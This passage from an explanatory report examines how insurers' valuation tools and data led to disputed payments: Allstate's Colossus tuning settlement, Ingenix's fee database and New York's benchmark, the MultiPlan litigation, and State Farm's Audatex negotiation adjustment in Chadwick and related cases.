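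The regulators' accounts of the ban on incentives differ. The agreement, which is the binding text, bars Allstate from rewarding adjusters and Evaluation Consultants for settling "above or below" the Colossus value, while New York's announcement describes a ban on rewards for settling "at or near" it. If Colossus recommends $10,000, the agreement's wording would allow a bonus for settling at exactly $10,000, which is the kind of pressure New York said the settlement had ended. The agreement also does not limit rewards for staying within the Evaluation Range.

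### The new tuning procedure

The procedure, set out in Exhibit D of the agreement, moves most tuning decisions to Allstate's head office:

1. Every 12 to 18 months, head office starts a tuning analysis. It aims for a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of closed claims paid above the Colossus recommendation.
2. Staff collect every Colossus claim closed since the last tuning. They drop claims with no payment, claims that paid no more than the bills and lost wages, claims where the injured person was partly at fault or another party shared the cost, claims with substantial disfigurement, and claims that reached the policy limit.
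3. Staff drop any remaining claim whose payment rate is at least three standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the median.
4. Staff flag claims paid at least 50 percent above or below the top of the range. A specialist for the region reviews them and may remove a claim only if factors that Colossus ignores significantly influenced the payment. Head office rechecks at least a tenth of the removals.
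5. Head office chooses a sample size for each region that gives "at least a 95% confidence level". CSC then merges the data from Allstate and Encompass.
6. If a region's payment rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02, head office generally changes the values, using CSC's recommendations. If a region goes two rounds without a change, head office reviews how staff there evaluate claims.
7. Head office enters the new values, checks a tenth of the changes, records the size of each change and archives the analysis.

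This procedure would make some kinds of steering harder, because regional managers can no longer choose the data as they like and an arbitrary 20 percent cut would appear in the records. The limit on claims paid above the recommendation also protects claimants. Suppose Colossus recommends $10,000 for each of ten claims, and Allstate pays $10,500 on eight and $8,000 on the other two. The payment rate is 1.00, but the program has undervalued eight of the ten claims, so Allstate would have to consider raising the program's values.

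The cut-offs for removing claims exclude only high payments whenever the standard deviation is more than a third of the median, because the lower cut-off is then negative and no payment can be. For example, if the median payment rate is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the cut-offs are 2.2 and minus 0.2. Some of the earlier exclusions remove low payments instead, such as dropping claims that paid nothing for pain, so the overall effect depends on the data.

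Jury verdicts are not on the list of exclusions, but they could still be removed from the sample. A large verdict could be excluded because it is more than three standard deviations from the median, or because a reviewer attributes it to a persuasive lawyer. The sampling rule is also incomplete because it sets a 95 percent confidence level without a margin of error. A small sample could meet the rule with a margin of 20 percent, which is far too wide to tell whether the payment rate is 0.98 or 1.02.

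A bigger problem is that the procedure compares Colossus only with what Allstate has been paying. Suppose an injury is worth $10,000, but the program's range runs from $6,400 to $8,000 and adjusters settle for $7,600 on average. The payment rate is 0.95, so the procedure calls for lowering the top of the range to $7,600, even though $8,000 was already too low. Claimants who hold out for more could push the top back up, as could Evaluation Consultants who set higher ranges. But if most settlements stay below the top, repeated tuning will keep lowering it.

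### What the critics said

Mark Romano had retired from Allstate by the time he read the settlement. He told Yerak that when he read it, he knew he "could no longer remain silent". The examiners had never contacted him, although he had been the head office expert on Colossus.

The agreement describes the Allstate employees interviewed as adjusters and other claims personnel, and it does not show that any of them had worked on tuning, which was a serious gap. The examiners also met Allstate's representatives several times and interviewed unnamed people who claimed to know its practices, but Allstate and CSC gave the formal presentations on the program. Romano and Hunter have another reason to distrust CSC's explanations, because Romano attended a 2006 meeting with CSC about new steps in the tuning analysis and recalls considerable discussion of how those steps would make Colossus harder for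 regulators to understand. They want examiners to interview everyone with access to the tuning program, including people the insurer has since moved to other jobs.

Romano and Hunter also objected that the agreement mentioned no review of data entry. The cancelled review of claim files would have been the obvious place to look for wrong entries. Allstate's future internal audits were to cover data entry, but they could not show what had happened over the previous fifteen years.

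Another objection was that the ban on incentives leaves out managers. If a manager's bonus depends on keeping the average payment low, the manager can press adjusters to settle for less without offering them any reward. Romano said average payments had partly determined his pay at Allstate. The examination covered the pay of claims personnel, but the agreement contains no findings about it.

The critics welcomed the letter to claimants but wanted Allstate to include the Colossus consultation report. The report would have let claimants check whether the adjuster had recorded their injuries correctly, reduced their medical bills or blamed them for part of the accident.

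Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Alert! Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* argued that the new tuning procedure was meant to fix problems that the regulators said they had not found. This is only partly fair, because the regulators did report inconsistent tuning, although they did not find underpayment. The alert also suggested that Allstate might have corrected its tuning before the examination began. It said that Allstate's high figure "may be satisfactory in most cases" once the company had reformed its tuning. By 2012 Romano and Hunter were more pessimistic and wrote that none of the new requirements had a substantive effect on tuning.

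The NAIC, the state regulators' joint body, promised to scrutinise claims software after their report came out, according to Law360's *NAIC Eyes Claims Software After Reports Of Lowballing*. It invited nearly a dozen vendors to its meeting in late 2012. Riker Danzig's *Bringing the Year to a Close* (2016) recounts that only three came. They presented their programs as tools that merely give insurers recommendations. The Consumer Federation of America asked for a comprehensive examination of major insurers and direct regulation of the vendors. The committee said it would keep studying the matter.

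In May 2014, the Consumer Federation of America (2014) wrote to the NAIC that it could see no further action. Hunter and Romano, who signed the letter, added a new technical objection that because tuning is cumulative, a better procedure does not remove an old bias. They argued that Allstate would have to reinstall Colossus and start again with new benchmark sessions.

The argument is sound if the earlier tuning was too low, but starting again might not fully solve the problem, because the adjusters in a new session could have spent years settling claims at the old values and come to regard them as normal. The agreement required new benchmark sessions for permanent impairments but nothing similar for the other injury values. Allstate expected to finish the new sessions in 2012 and repeat them at least every five years.

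Hunter and Romano also complained in the letter that the examiners had not said whether any region's values had stayed the same for years while prices rose. The new review after two unchanged rounds partly addresses this for later years. Finally, they wanted states to consider banning such programs, arguing that each person feels pain differently and that other people's past settlements should not determine the value of someone's pain. That objection would apply equally to an adjuster who looks up similar cases by hand.

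### Whether the examination could have found underpayment

The regulators would have needed to know what a large sample of Allstate's claims was worth to find that it had not systematically underpaid. The agreement mentions no independent estimate of this. It reports only two percentages from the data on nearly two million claims. Allstate used Colossus on about half of its motor injury claims, and it settled more than 90 percent of those within the Evaluation Range.

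Allstate's own employees set the Evaluation Range, so a high percentage for the second figure shows only that adjusters settled where their colleagues expected them to. If every range had been 20 percent too low, the figure could still have been 90 percent. It would have been more useful to know how often Evaluation Consultants departed from the Colossus recommendation and by how much. Large and frequent departures would have supported Allstate's position that the program only advised its staff.

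The data were also poorly suited to comparing payments before and after Allstate introduced Colossus in 1995 and 1996, because the long run of data covered only claims in which Allstate had used the program. The 2008 data included claims handled without Colossus, but those may have involved different injuries, so a difference in payments would not have shown that the program was the cause.

Rising payments would not have settled the question either. Suppose a typical claim once paid $5,000 for medical bills and $5,000 for pain, and now pays $7,000 for bills and $4,000 for pain. The total has risen 10 percent, but the payment for pain has fallen 20 percent. For this reason, Romano and Hunter urge regulators to analyse the two parts separately.

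The cancelled file review could have produced a usable benchmark. Regulators could have drawn claims at random, removed the Colossus figures and the amounts paid, and asked independent reviewers to value the injuries from the medical records. If the reviewers' values typically differed from the payments by 50 percent in either direction, a sample of 400 files would give the average gap to within about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a 20 percent shortfall. If three reviewers each spent two hours on every file, the work would take 2,400 hours, compared with the 8,500 that the contractor spent. People could dispute the choice of reviewers, since retired adjusters and claimants' lawyers would probably value pain differently, but regulators could have reported both sets of values.

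The examiners may have made comparisons that remain in their confidential papers. The public record shows only that they looked for a written rule, an improper tuning decision or some other sign of a company-wide policy, and reported finding none. It also does not explain the internal memo about tuning Colossus 20 percent below past payments. The agreement confirms that the examiners had documents from Hensley, but does not mention the memo or explain why such a discount would not have led to underpayment.

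Romano and Hunter proposed another way to get a benchmark. They expected Allstate to install Colossus at Esurance, an insurer it had recently bought. Regulators could take claims that Esurance's staff had valued before the installation, run them through Colossus, and compare the results.

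## Ingenix: a medical fee database owned by an insurer

In January 2009, two months before regulators opened their examination of Allstate, the New York Attorney General's office published a comparison of the rate insurers were using for a doctor's office visit with the going rate, which it had calculated from more than a million doctors' bills. The Allstate examiners never reported a comparison of this kind. The insurers' rate came from Ingenix, which was owned by UnitedHealth, then the second largest health insurer in the country.

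### How a percentile sets the payment

Doctors in an insurer's network have agreed to a price, but those outside it have not and can bill the patient for whatever the insurer leaves unpaid. Many people pay higher premiums for plans that cover both. These plans commonly promise to pay 80 or 90 percent of the usual and customary charge for the area.

Ingenix sold insurers a table of percentiles for each procedure and area. Many insurers used the 80th percentile, the amount that 80 percent of bills do not exceed. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *Underpayments to Consumers by the Health Insurance Industry* (2009) reproduces a table for a diagnostic colonoscopy, with $764 at the 50th percentile, $907 at the 80th and $1,105 at the 95th. If a doctor charges $1,105 and the plan pays 80 percent of the 80th percentile, the insurer pays about $726 and the patient pays $379. The patient's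 payment covers $181 of the $907 and the $198 above it. If the 80th percentile were $100 lower, the insurer would pay $80 less and the patient would pay $80 more.

Insurers could choose which percentile to pay. Paduda (2008), an industry consultant, cited Ingenix figures for a 15-minute office visit in New York City of $150 at the 75th percentile and $300 at the 90th. An insurer that pays at the higher level has to charge higher premiums, so a low percentile can be fair if customers know about it. The lawsuits and investigations mainly concerned whether Ingenix's percentiles matched what doctors charged.

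### Who owned and supplied the data

The insurers' trade association, HIAA, created the main fee database in 1973. Ingenix bought its largest competitor in 1997 and the HIAA database a year later, which left insurers with no other commercial source. Insurers that sent Ingenix their claims data could get discounts of more than 50 percent on its products. The companies that owned the database, supplied its data and used its figures to set payments therefore all saved money when the figures were low.

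Ingenix's contracts barred insurers from showing the data to outsiders, except for individual fees needed to process a claim. The contracts also made each insurer solely responsible for the rates it paid, much as CSC's agreements made insurers responsible for tuning decisions. Some insurers told patients that the figures came from HIAA, which had ceased to exist in 2003. One insurer gave this explanation in September 2008 when it rejected a patient's appeal.

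A patient could still make a rough check. In 2001, Aetna told Jill Faddis of Seattle that the usual charge for her husband's $140 visit to a gum specialist was $65. She phoned every gum specialist in her area and found that they charged between $110 and $163. This was good evidence that the $65 figure was wrong, but she had no effective way to challenge it. The couple paid the $75 difference.

### New York's independent benchmark

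Attorney General Andrew Cuomo announced an industry-wide investigation in February 2008, and his office subpoenaed more than a dozen insurers. Lacewell, Dering and colleagues (2009), in *The Consumer Reimbursement System Is Code Blue*, the office's report, describe how the investigators built their benchmark. They gathered bills for ordinary office visits in five New York counties from 2004 to 2007, all of them sent to the insurers under investigation. They then took the 80th percentile of the bills for each type of visit and compared it with Ingenix's. The results for 2007 in two counties were:

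| Type of visit (billing code) | Manhattan, from bills | Manhattan, Ingenix | Erie County, from bills | Erie County, Ingenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest (99211) | $125 | $100 | $45 | $36–$37 |
| Minor problem (99212) | $150 | $125 | $68 | $53–$61 |
| Low to moderate severity (99213) | $185 | $160 | $84 | $70–$78 |
| Moderate to high severity (99214) | $250 | $225 | $130 | $105–$122 |
| More complex (99215) | $355 | $350 | $200 | $145–$182 |
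| Highly complex (99245) | $550 | $550 | $373 | $276–$340 |

In Manhattan, the gap ranged from zero for the most complex visits to 20 percent for the simplest. In Erie County, which includes Buffalo, it reached 28 percent, which the office used in its main finding.

The 28 percent figure may be too high because Ingenix had separate rates for different zip codes in Erie County, while the investigators calculated one rate for the whole county. A correct Ingenix rate for an area where doctors charge less would look too low. However, the county's 80th percentile cannot be higher than the 80th percentile in its most expensive area, and even Ingenix's highest rates were 6 to 18 percent below the county figure. Ingenix must therefore have understated charges by at least that much somewhere in the county.

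The office also estimated that Americans had lost at least hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years. That estimate is much less certain, because it extrapolates from a few types of office visit in one state to the whole country. The investigators acknowledged that a database for paying real claims would have to be more rigorous than theirs.

The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that doctors' list charges are not real transaction prices. That is a reasonable argument against basing insurance payments on billed charges at all, but it does not explain why Ingenix's tables, which the company said reported billed charges, were lower than the bills.

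The Senate committee's staff then asked 18 large insurers outside the New York settlements about their practices. All but one said that they or an affiliate had used Ingenix data to pay claims. One insurer used the data in 2008 for most of its roughly 5 million out-of-network doctor visits. New Jersey required many small employers' plans to use Ingenix's 80th percentile, so an insurer there could underpay patients while following the state's rules. The committee based its statement that consumers had lost billions on the earlier lawsuits and New York's work, because its staff did not build their own benchmark.

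### How high charges dropped out of the data

New York's comparison measured the gap but could not identify its cause. Bernard Siskin, a statistician working for patients who sued the insurer Health Net, examined how the database was made. He reported that Aetna, the largest contributor, removed the highest 20 percent of its valid charges before sending its data to Ingenix.

Suppose an insurer has 100 bills for one procedure, at $101, $102 and so on up to $200. Eighty of them are for $180 or less, so the 80th percentile is $180. If the insurer removes the 20 highest, 80 bills remain, and the 80th percentile is now the 64th bill, which is for $164. The insurer can still say that it pays at the 80th percentile, but it pays at the 64th percentile of the original bills, about 9 percent less. If a second insurer adds 100 bills for the same amounts without removing any, the 80th percentile of the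 combined data is $172, so one contributor's trimming lowers the rate for every insurer that uses the table.

*McCoy v. Health Net, Inc* (Hochberg, 2008), the opinion approving a settlement of the patients' lawsuit, describes how Ingenix then removed more bills. For each billing code, Ingenix divided the mean charge by the median. If the result was above 1.5, or 2.5 for surgery, it deleted all the bills for that code. In the opinion's example, an insurer submits 200 bills for $10, 100 for $30 and 200 for $100. The mean is $50 and the median is $30, so the ratio is 1.67 and Ingenix would delete all 500 bills. But the $100 bills could be for long visits with a physician and the $10 bills for short visits with an assistant.

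This test is lopsided because a few very expensive bills can trigger a deletion by pulling the mean above the median, but very cheap bills can't, since they pull the mean down. Medical charges usually have more extreme values at the high end, because some patients need complex surgery or highly specialised doctors. Removing mistakes is a legitimate aim, as it is when insurers drop outliers from Colossus's tuning data, but Ingenix did not check whether the high bills were mistakes.

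The Senate staff also found that an insurer that contributed more than 5 million dental claims a month sent Ingenix the average charge for each procedure in each zip code instead of the individual bills. In the example above, this would replace 100 bills from $101 to $200 with an average of $150.50, and the 80th percentile would fall from $180 to $150.50. The insurer said it sent averages because it had so many claims, which may be true. Averaging also raises the lowest percentiles, but that didn't help patients whose insurers paid at the 80th.

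Other flaws made the tables unreliable, though not always too low. Ingenix did not record who had treated the patient, so a specialist's bill went into the same pool as a nurse's. That probably lowered the rate for patients who saw specialists and raised it for those who saw nurses. For about 90 percent of billing codes, Ingenix had fewer than nine bills in an area and derived a rate from other procedures. Siskin objected that this method assumed charges varied equally for every procedure. Where charges for a procedure varied more than the method assumed, the derived 80th percentile was too low.

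### The company's reply

UnitedHealth denied wrongdoing during the investigation, according to American Medical News (2008). Its chief executive, Stephen Hemsley, told the Senate committee that paying whatever doctors billed was "simply not economically tenable". He regretted that the company had not recognised "the appearance of this conflict" sooner, but did not admit that the conflict had affected the figures. Andy Slavitt, the head of Ingenix, said the company analysed contributors' data to check that they were accurate and complete.

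Slavitt's assurance is hard to reconcile with earlier testimony by Carla Gee, who managed research and development for the databases. She said that Ingenix did occasional audits but was "at the mercy" of insurers to send accurate data. She conceded that Ingenix had never tested whether its percentiles matched what doctors in an area charged. In 2008, a Massachusetts appeals court ruled in *Davekos v. Liberty Mutual* that the data were too unreliable to use as evidence.

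Steve Parente, a health economist who had worked for one of the insurers named in the Senate report, offered a broader defence in MPR News' *Faulty health care database costs consumers billions* (2009). He said the real problem was that health care is priced without fixed rules. Hemsley's and Parente's points explain why insurers need some limit on what they pay, but don't justify calculating that limit from incomplete data.

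### The settlements and FAIR Health

On the day New York published its report, UnitedHealth agreed to close both databases and pay $50 million towards an independent non-profit replacement. Eleven other insurers, including Aetna and Cigna, later agreed to stop using Ingenix's rates and to contribute to the replacement. The new non-profit, FAIR Health, received almost $100 million in settlement money and worked with a research network based at Syracuse University, according to Fierce Healthcare. Patients would be able to look up prices on a public website.

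In June 2009, New York's insurance department issued a regulation barring insurers from using usual and customary rates supplied by anyone with a financial interest in those rates. The ban applied to rates from medical associations and health care providers as well as from insurers, because doctors gain when the rates are too high.

Independent ownership removes the database owner's reason to lower the figures. The new body would still need to check the data, because a contributor could trim the billing data it submits, and insurers would not have to use the figures. Paduda had already reported in 2008 that insurers were moving to a percentage, typically 110 to 140 percent, of what Medicare, the federal programme for older people, pays. Medicare paid $70 for the New York City office visit, so an insurer would allow $77 to $98, compared with $150 at Ingenix's 75th percentile. An insurer could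 pay much less this way without altering any data, provided its policies no longer promised the usual and customary rate.

Patients and doctors also won money through class actions. In 2008, Health Net agreed to pay $215 million, including about $70 million in lawyers' fees. It also agreed to stop using Ingenix once it had a new method, and to add 14.5 percent to Ingenix's figures until then. That increase would correct rates that were 12.7 percent too low, which is close to the gaps New York found for common visits in Manhattan. But the two sides negotiated the 14.5 percent, so it is not a second measurement of how low the rates were.

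The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, had sued UnitedHealth in 2000, together with other plaintiffs. UnitedHealth agreed in January 2009 to settle for $350 million. Crowell & Moring's *Managed Care Lawsuit Watch* (2009) reports that the judge, Lawrence McKenna, first refused to approve the settlement and asked for better data, then gave preliminary approval that December. In his order in *American Medical Association v. United Healthcare Corporation*, McKenna accepted an estimate that bills had exceeded the amounts UnitedHealth allowed by $4.76 billion. The class had about 21 million members, so the settlement came to less than $17 each before lawyers' fees.

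The $4.76 billion does not measure underpayment, because even an accurate 80th percentile would leave the most expensive bills partly unpaid. McKenna thought the more natural measure was the difference between what UnitedHealth paid and what a properly calculated rate would have required. He also noted that the plaintiffs would still have to prove at trial that the databases were flawed, and that he knew of no decision establishing this. Hochberg had described the flaws at length, but only to decide whether a settlement was fair, after hearing from an expert the patients had hired. New York's comparison is therefore the best public evidence that the rates were too low, but no court tested it at a trial.

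### MultiPlan and the return of shared pricing

A newer set of lawsuits concerns MultiPlan, a data company now called Claritev, whose tools recommend what insurers should pay for out-of-network care. The main plaintiffs this time are doctors and hospitals, who allege that competing insurers pooled claims data through MultiPlan and used its algorithms to hold payments down together, which would be illegal price-fixing. One hospital group put the underpayments at about $19 billion a year, according to Becker's *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga*. Claritev denies the allegations and says it neither sets payment rates nor makes final payment decisions.

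The plaintiffs need a different benchmark from New York's. The Attorney General could compare Ingenix's tables with doctors' bills because insurers had promised to pay a rate based on those bills. In a price-fixing case, plaintiffs have to compare actual payments with what insurers would have paid if they had competed, which bills don't show. They could use payments by insurers that did not use MultiPlan as the benchmark. But these insurers were affected too, according to a complaint filed in July 2026 against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and administrators (Romero, 2026, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*). If that is true, their payments are also too low, and the benchmark would understate the harm.

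Courts have disagreed about whether such claims can proceed. In 2024, a California judge dismissed a case after MultiPlan argued that reimbursement rates are not prices that companies can fix under that state's antitrust law. A federal judge in New York dismissed another in 2025. But in June 2025, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Illinois, who is handling more than 100 consolidated lawsuits, let the federal and state antitrust claims go ahead. His ruling means that the alleged conduct would break the law if proved, but it does not decide whether the allegations are true.

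In June 2026, Kennelly also refused to let the defendants argue that the doctors' own improper billing barred their claims, according to *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) from the Colorado Medical Society, one of the plaintiffs. Arizona's attorney general filed a separate suit against MultiPlan and eight insurers that month. MultiPlan has disclosed that it received a grand jury subpoena from the Justice Department in 2024, and says the department has never identified it as a target. In the summer of 2026, the two sides in the Illinois litigation were still exchanging evidence and discussing how the defendants would hand over source code, while lawyers prepared 36 plaintiffs' cases for trial.

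## State Farm and the typical negotiation adjustment

For several years State Farm valued wrecked cars from dealers' advertised prices but took a percentage off most of those prices, on the assumption that buyers haggle. Its valuation reports called this adjustment "typical negotiation". Policyholders sued over it in several states and won in Arkansas and Washington with very different arguments.

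### How Audatex valued a car

The valuations came from Autosource, a program run by the vendor Audatex. According to the appeals court opinions in *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co* (Murphy, Bush and Gibbons, 2026), Autosource found similar cars for sale, reduced their advertised prices by the negotiation adjustment, and then adjusted the results for differences in mileage and equipment. The average of these adjusted prices became the proposed actual cash value, which a claims handler reviewed.

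For example, Jessica Clippinger, a policyholder in Tennessee, lost her 2017 Dodge minivan in an accident in May 2019. Autosource found four similar minivans with advertised prices from $15,800 to $18,803. It took 5 percent off each price, or $790 to $940, as a negotiation adjustment. After it also adjusted for mileage and equipment, the average was $14,490, and State Farm paid that amount. Without the negotiation adjustment and with everything else the same, the value would have been between $15,280 and $15,430.

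The policyholders' lawyers in the Washington case, Whitmore, Trivett and colleagues (2025), say in their *Brief in Opposition* that the percentage depended only on the car's price band, not on make, model, age, condition or local demand. The full list of percentages fits on one sheet of paper, which the court has sealed.

Some of the percentages are known from individual claims. State Farm applied a 9 percent adjustment when it valued Faysal Jama's 2009 Honda Civic at $6,939, and a 5 percent adjustment when it valued James Kelley's 2020 Ford Explorer at $54,056. The owner of the cheaper car lost a larger share of its value. That could be accurate if buyers of cheap cars bargain harder, but a single percentage for a whole price band will be wrong for many of the cars in it. Two cars advertised at $7,000 would get the same adjustment even if one had several interested buyers and the other had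 sat unsold for months.

Autosource was supposed to skip the adjustment when it had a car's actual sale price or when the seller was a "no-haggle" dealer. Murphy and colleagues mention evidence that Audatex sometimes applied it to cars from no-haggle dealers. For those cars the adjustment would be a mistake, whether or not buyers negotiate at other dealers.

### An owner who objected

Most owners had little chance to notice the adjustment. Claims handlers gave owners the Autosource report only on request, according to *Ngethpharat v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (Pechman, 2021), the order that first certified a class in Washington. The plaintiffs alleged that the report disclosed the adjustment in a footnote and did not explain how Audatex had calculated it.

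In late 2019 or soon after, State Farm offered Anysa Ngethpharat $13,378 for her 2014 Subaru. The valuation report had taken 7 percent off the prices of two comparable cars and 6 percent off two more expensive ones, which lowered her car's value by $919.75. She objected through a lawyer and sent State Farm her own list of comparable cars.

State Farm's practice was to never "back out" the adjustment, but it would consider quotes from two dealers instead. It obtained a second Autosource report based on two such quotes, with no negotiation adjustment, and paid the new value of $13,948.

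Ngethpharat therefore got $570 more by objecting. Without the adjustment, her first offer would have been about $14,298, or $350 more than the dealers' quotes. So if the quotes were accurate, the adjustment made the first offer too low, but removing it would have made the offer slightly too high. The quotes may have been low, though, and one car is too little evidence to tell.

Pechman excluded Ngethpharat and 455 other owners from the class because State Farm had not based their payments on a report with the adjustment. More than 58,000 people remained in the class, so fewer than 1 percent of the owners had avoided the adjustment.

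State Farm argued that most owners had agreed to its valuations. Its expert surveyed 4,000 policyholders, and about 82 percent of the 427 who replied said they were satisfied with the amount of their settlement. But the survey did not include a question about whether they knew about or accepted the negotiation adjustment. Owners' satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy if they have not seen how the insurer reached its figure, and Pechman rejected State Farm's argument.

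### Who was responsible for the adjustment

With Colossus, the vendor's contracts made insurers responsible for tuning. State Farm took the opposite position on Autosource. Its *Defendant's Answer to Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in an Illinois case, denied that State Farm, "as opposed to Audatex", had ever used the adjustment. It also denied that the adjustment was arbitrary. The plaintiffs' law firm, Seeger Weiss, alleges in *State Farm Fraudulently Undervalued Total Loss Vehicles* that the vendor applied the adjustment on State Farm's instructions.

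It is unclear who chose the percentages, but State Farm chose the vendor and decided how to use its reports. According to Pechman, claims handlers needed a manager's approval to value a car with anything other than the Autosource report. State Farm was therefore responsible for keeping the adjustment in its offers, even if Audatex had calculated every percentage.

State Farm had also valued cars without this kind of deduction. According to Seeger Weiss, it had settled an earlier California lawsuit, *Garner*, by agreeing to stop using a similar adjustment from another vendor, Mitchell, in that state. State Farm replied in the Illinois case that *Garner* concerned a different product and a specific California regulation. That is a fair legal distinction, but State Farm would still have learned from *Garner* that policyholders objected to deductions for haggling.

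### Chadwick v. State Farm

State Farm valued Rose Chadwick's car at $4,121 after it was declared a total loss in December 2020. According to Insurance Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026), Autosource had reduced the prices of four comparable cars by about 9 percent. Without that reduction, and ignoring any other adjustments, the value would have been about $4,530. The difference of roughly $400 was large relative to Chadwick's net payment of $1,383.

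She sued State Farm for breach of contract in federal court in Arkansas in November 2021, a month after the company stopped using Audatex. State Farm's policy promised to pay the "actual cash value" of a totaled car but did not define the term, so Judge D.P. Marshall had to decide what it meant.

In *Chadwick v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, the parties disagreed about what "actual cash value" meant in the policy. State Farm argued that it meant fair market value, which takes account of bargaining. Chadwick argued that it meant the cost of replacing the car, minus depreciation. Judge Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found both definitions reasonable. Arkansas law resolves an ambiguous policy term in the policyholder's favour, so he adopted Chadwick's definition. He left it to the jury to decide whether the replacement cost should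 allow for haggling.

Marshall also let both sides' experts testify. Jason Merritt, who had appraised more than 1,000 vehicles, considered the adjustment inconsistent with appraisal standards. Kirk Felix, a consultant to more than 300 used-car dealerships, would explain how dealers set prices now that buyers compare them online. Chadwick objected to State Farm's expert on survey research, Philip Fernbach, because the company would not identify the people he had surveyed, so her lawyers could not question them. Marshall ruled that her lawyers could raise this weakness when cross-examining Fernbach.

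The trial lasted five days in June 2025. By then the class included about 37,000 policyholders in Arkansas, according to *Jury Finds State Farm Breached Contract to Pay Cash Value* (Cousins, 2025). Audatex had joined the case as an intervenor, a party that enters a lawsuit to protect its own interests.

### What was wrong with the statistics

Phillip Johnson, an economist who testified for the policyholders, told the jury that Audatex's method was statistically unsound and systematically lowered State Farm's valuations. His own firm, Econ One, describes this testimony in *$15.6M Settlement Follows Jury Verdict in Total Loss Class Action* (2026), which gives his conclusion but none of the calculations behind it.

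The complaint in the Washington case contains more specific criticisms of the same adjustment. The plaintiffs alleged that Audatex:

- averaged the gap between asking and sale prices across all vehicles, then sorted the results into price bands and rounded them;
- used regional data covering several years, with no correction for the season;
- took sale prices from dealers and from state tax and licensing departments, where the recorded price could be lower than the real one;
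- had never tested the data for accuracy.

These are allegations, and Johnson may have relied on other flaws. The criticism of the recorded prices is the most serious, because the alleged errors would push the adjustment in one direction. According to the complaint, some records left out the value of the buyer's trade-in, and some buyers underreported the price to save on sales tax.

Suppose ten cars are advertised at $10,000 and all sell for that price. Nine buyers pay in cash, and the tenth pays $5,000 in cash and trades in an old car worth $5,000. If the records show only the cash, the average recorded price is $9,500, which looks like a negotiated discount of 5 percent even though nobody negotiated.

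Clippinger made a related argument in Tennessee. She said that State Farm's data overestimated how many cars sold below their advertised price, and that online competition had led dealers to post prices that left no room for bargaining.

State Farm's main answer was that asking prices overstate a car's value. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to review the Washington case, the company argued that "every savvy buyer knows" most cars sell for less than the advertised price. It also said Autosource drew on a database of more than 70 million vehicles and worked hard to keep the adjustments sound. A large database reduces random error but would not correct sale prices that were recorded too low.

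Cousins reports that the defence also told the Arkansas jury that buyers can negotiate an online price down. Lawyers for State Farm and Audatex did not respond to her request for comment. A State Farm spokesperson told her that the company always tries to pay what it owes, and that customers can submit more information or use an outside appraiser.

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a car advertised at $10,000 typically sells for $9,800, and Autosource deducts 9 percent. State Farm would pay $9,100, which is $700 too little, but adding back the full $900 would overpay the owner by $200. Even if the method behind the adjustment is unsound, the right adjustment may not be zero. To measure the error, someone would have to compare the advertised prices of a large sample of cars with what buyers paid for them, including the value of any trade-in.

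### The verdict

The jury did not have to calculate the right adjustment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Verdict* (2025) form asked three questions:

1. Did State Farm break its contract to pay actual cash value by applying the negotiation adjustment?
2. Did the law bar Chadwick and the other class members from disputing State Farm's valuations now?
3. Were their damages the difference between the Autosource value with the adjustment and the value without it?

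On June 13, 2025, the jury answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Brian Glasser, the class's lead trial lawyer, told Cousins that the unanimous verdict allowed a formula to determine the damages, as the third question proposed.

The first answer does not show why the jurors thought State Farm had broken its contract. They may have accepted Johnson's criticism of the statistics, or they may have decided that the cost of replacing a car should never include a deduction for haggling, in which case the quality of Audatex's data would not have mattered. Glasser said his team had shown the jury that reducing online prices was not how to calculate cash value, which fits the second explanation at least as well. The verdict is therefore strong evidence that State Farm broke this contract, but weaker evidence that Audatex's percentages were inaccurate.

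Glasser also said that it had cost "half a million dollars to reverse engineer what the computer was doing". He argued that nobody who had lost $600 could pay for that alone. Split among 37,000 policyholders, it comes to less than $14 each. Glasser is a lawyer and gave the figure in an interview while arguing in favor of class actions, but even a tenth of that amount would be far more than $600.

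All the percentages fit on one page, but they show only how much Audatex deducted. Testing whether the deductions were justified was expensive because it meant working back to the sales data and the choices Audatex had made in processing them. An owner could see some of the sales data in a valuation report, but had no practical way to examine those choices.

### A settlement for about half the estimated damages

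Glasser estimated the damages at $30 million to $40 million, or about $810 to $1,080 per policyholder. In the same interview, he mentioned a loss of $600 each, which would total $22.2 million, so his estimate may include interest or other additions.

The parties settled for $15.6 million, and the judge gave preliminary approval on March 27, 2026 (Kim, 2026, *State Farm Inks $15.6M Deal In Totaled Car Payout Class Action*). The settlement is 39 to 52 percent of Glasser's estimate, or 70 percent of the lower total.

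Accepting less after winning at trial can make sense because State Farm could still appeal. Federal appeals courts had already thrown out class certification in similar cases against Progressive, another large insurer. If the same had happened in Arkansas, the policyholders could have lost the verdict and been left to sue individually over a few hundred dollars each. State Farm avoided the risk of paying the full amount. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to PropertyCasualty360's *$15M State Farm ACV settlement gets preliminary approval* (2026).

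The consumer website Top Class Actions reported that the average payment would be about $489, although the amounts would depend on how many people claimed. At that average, $15.6 million would cover about 32,000 payments, enough for most of the class. But policyholders had to submit a claim form by August 19, 2026, and in many class actions only a small share of eligible people do so.

The court scheduled the final approval hearing for July 15, 2026. The outcome is unconfirmed, so it is uncertain whether the settlement took effect.

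### The Washington cases

Washington State has unusually detailed rules for valuing wrecked cars. An insurer must base its offer on "itemized and verifiable dollar amounts" for cars that were on sale within 90 days of the loss. It may then make "appropriate deductions or additions for options, mileage or condition", but the rule does not mention haggling.

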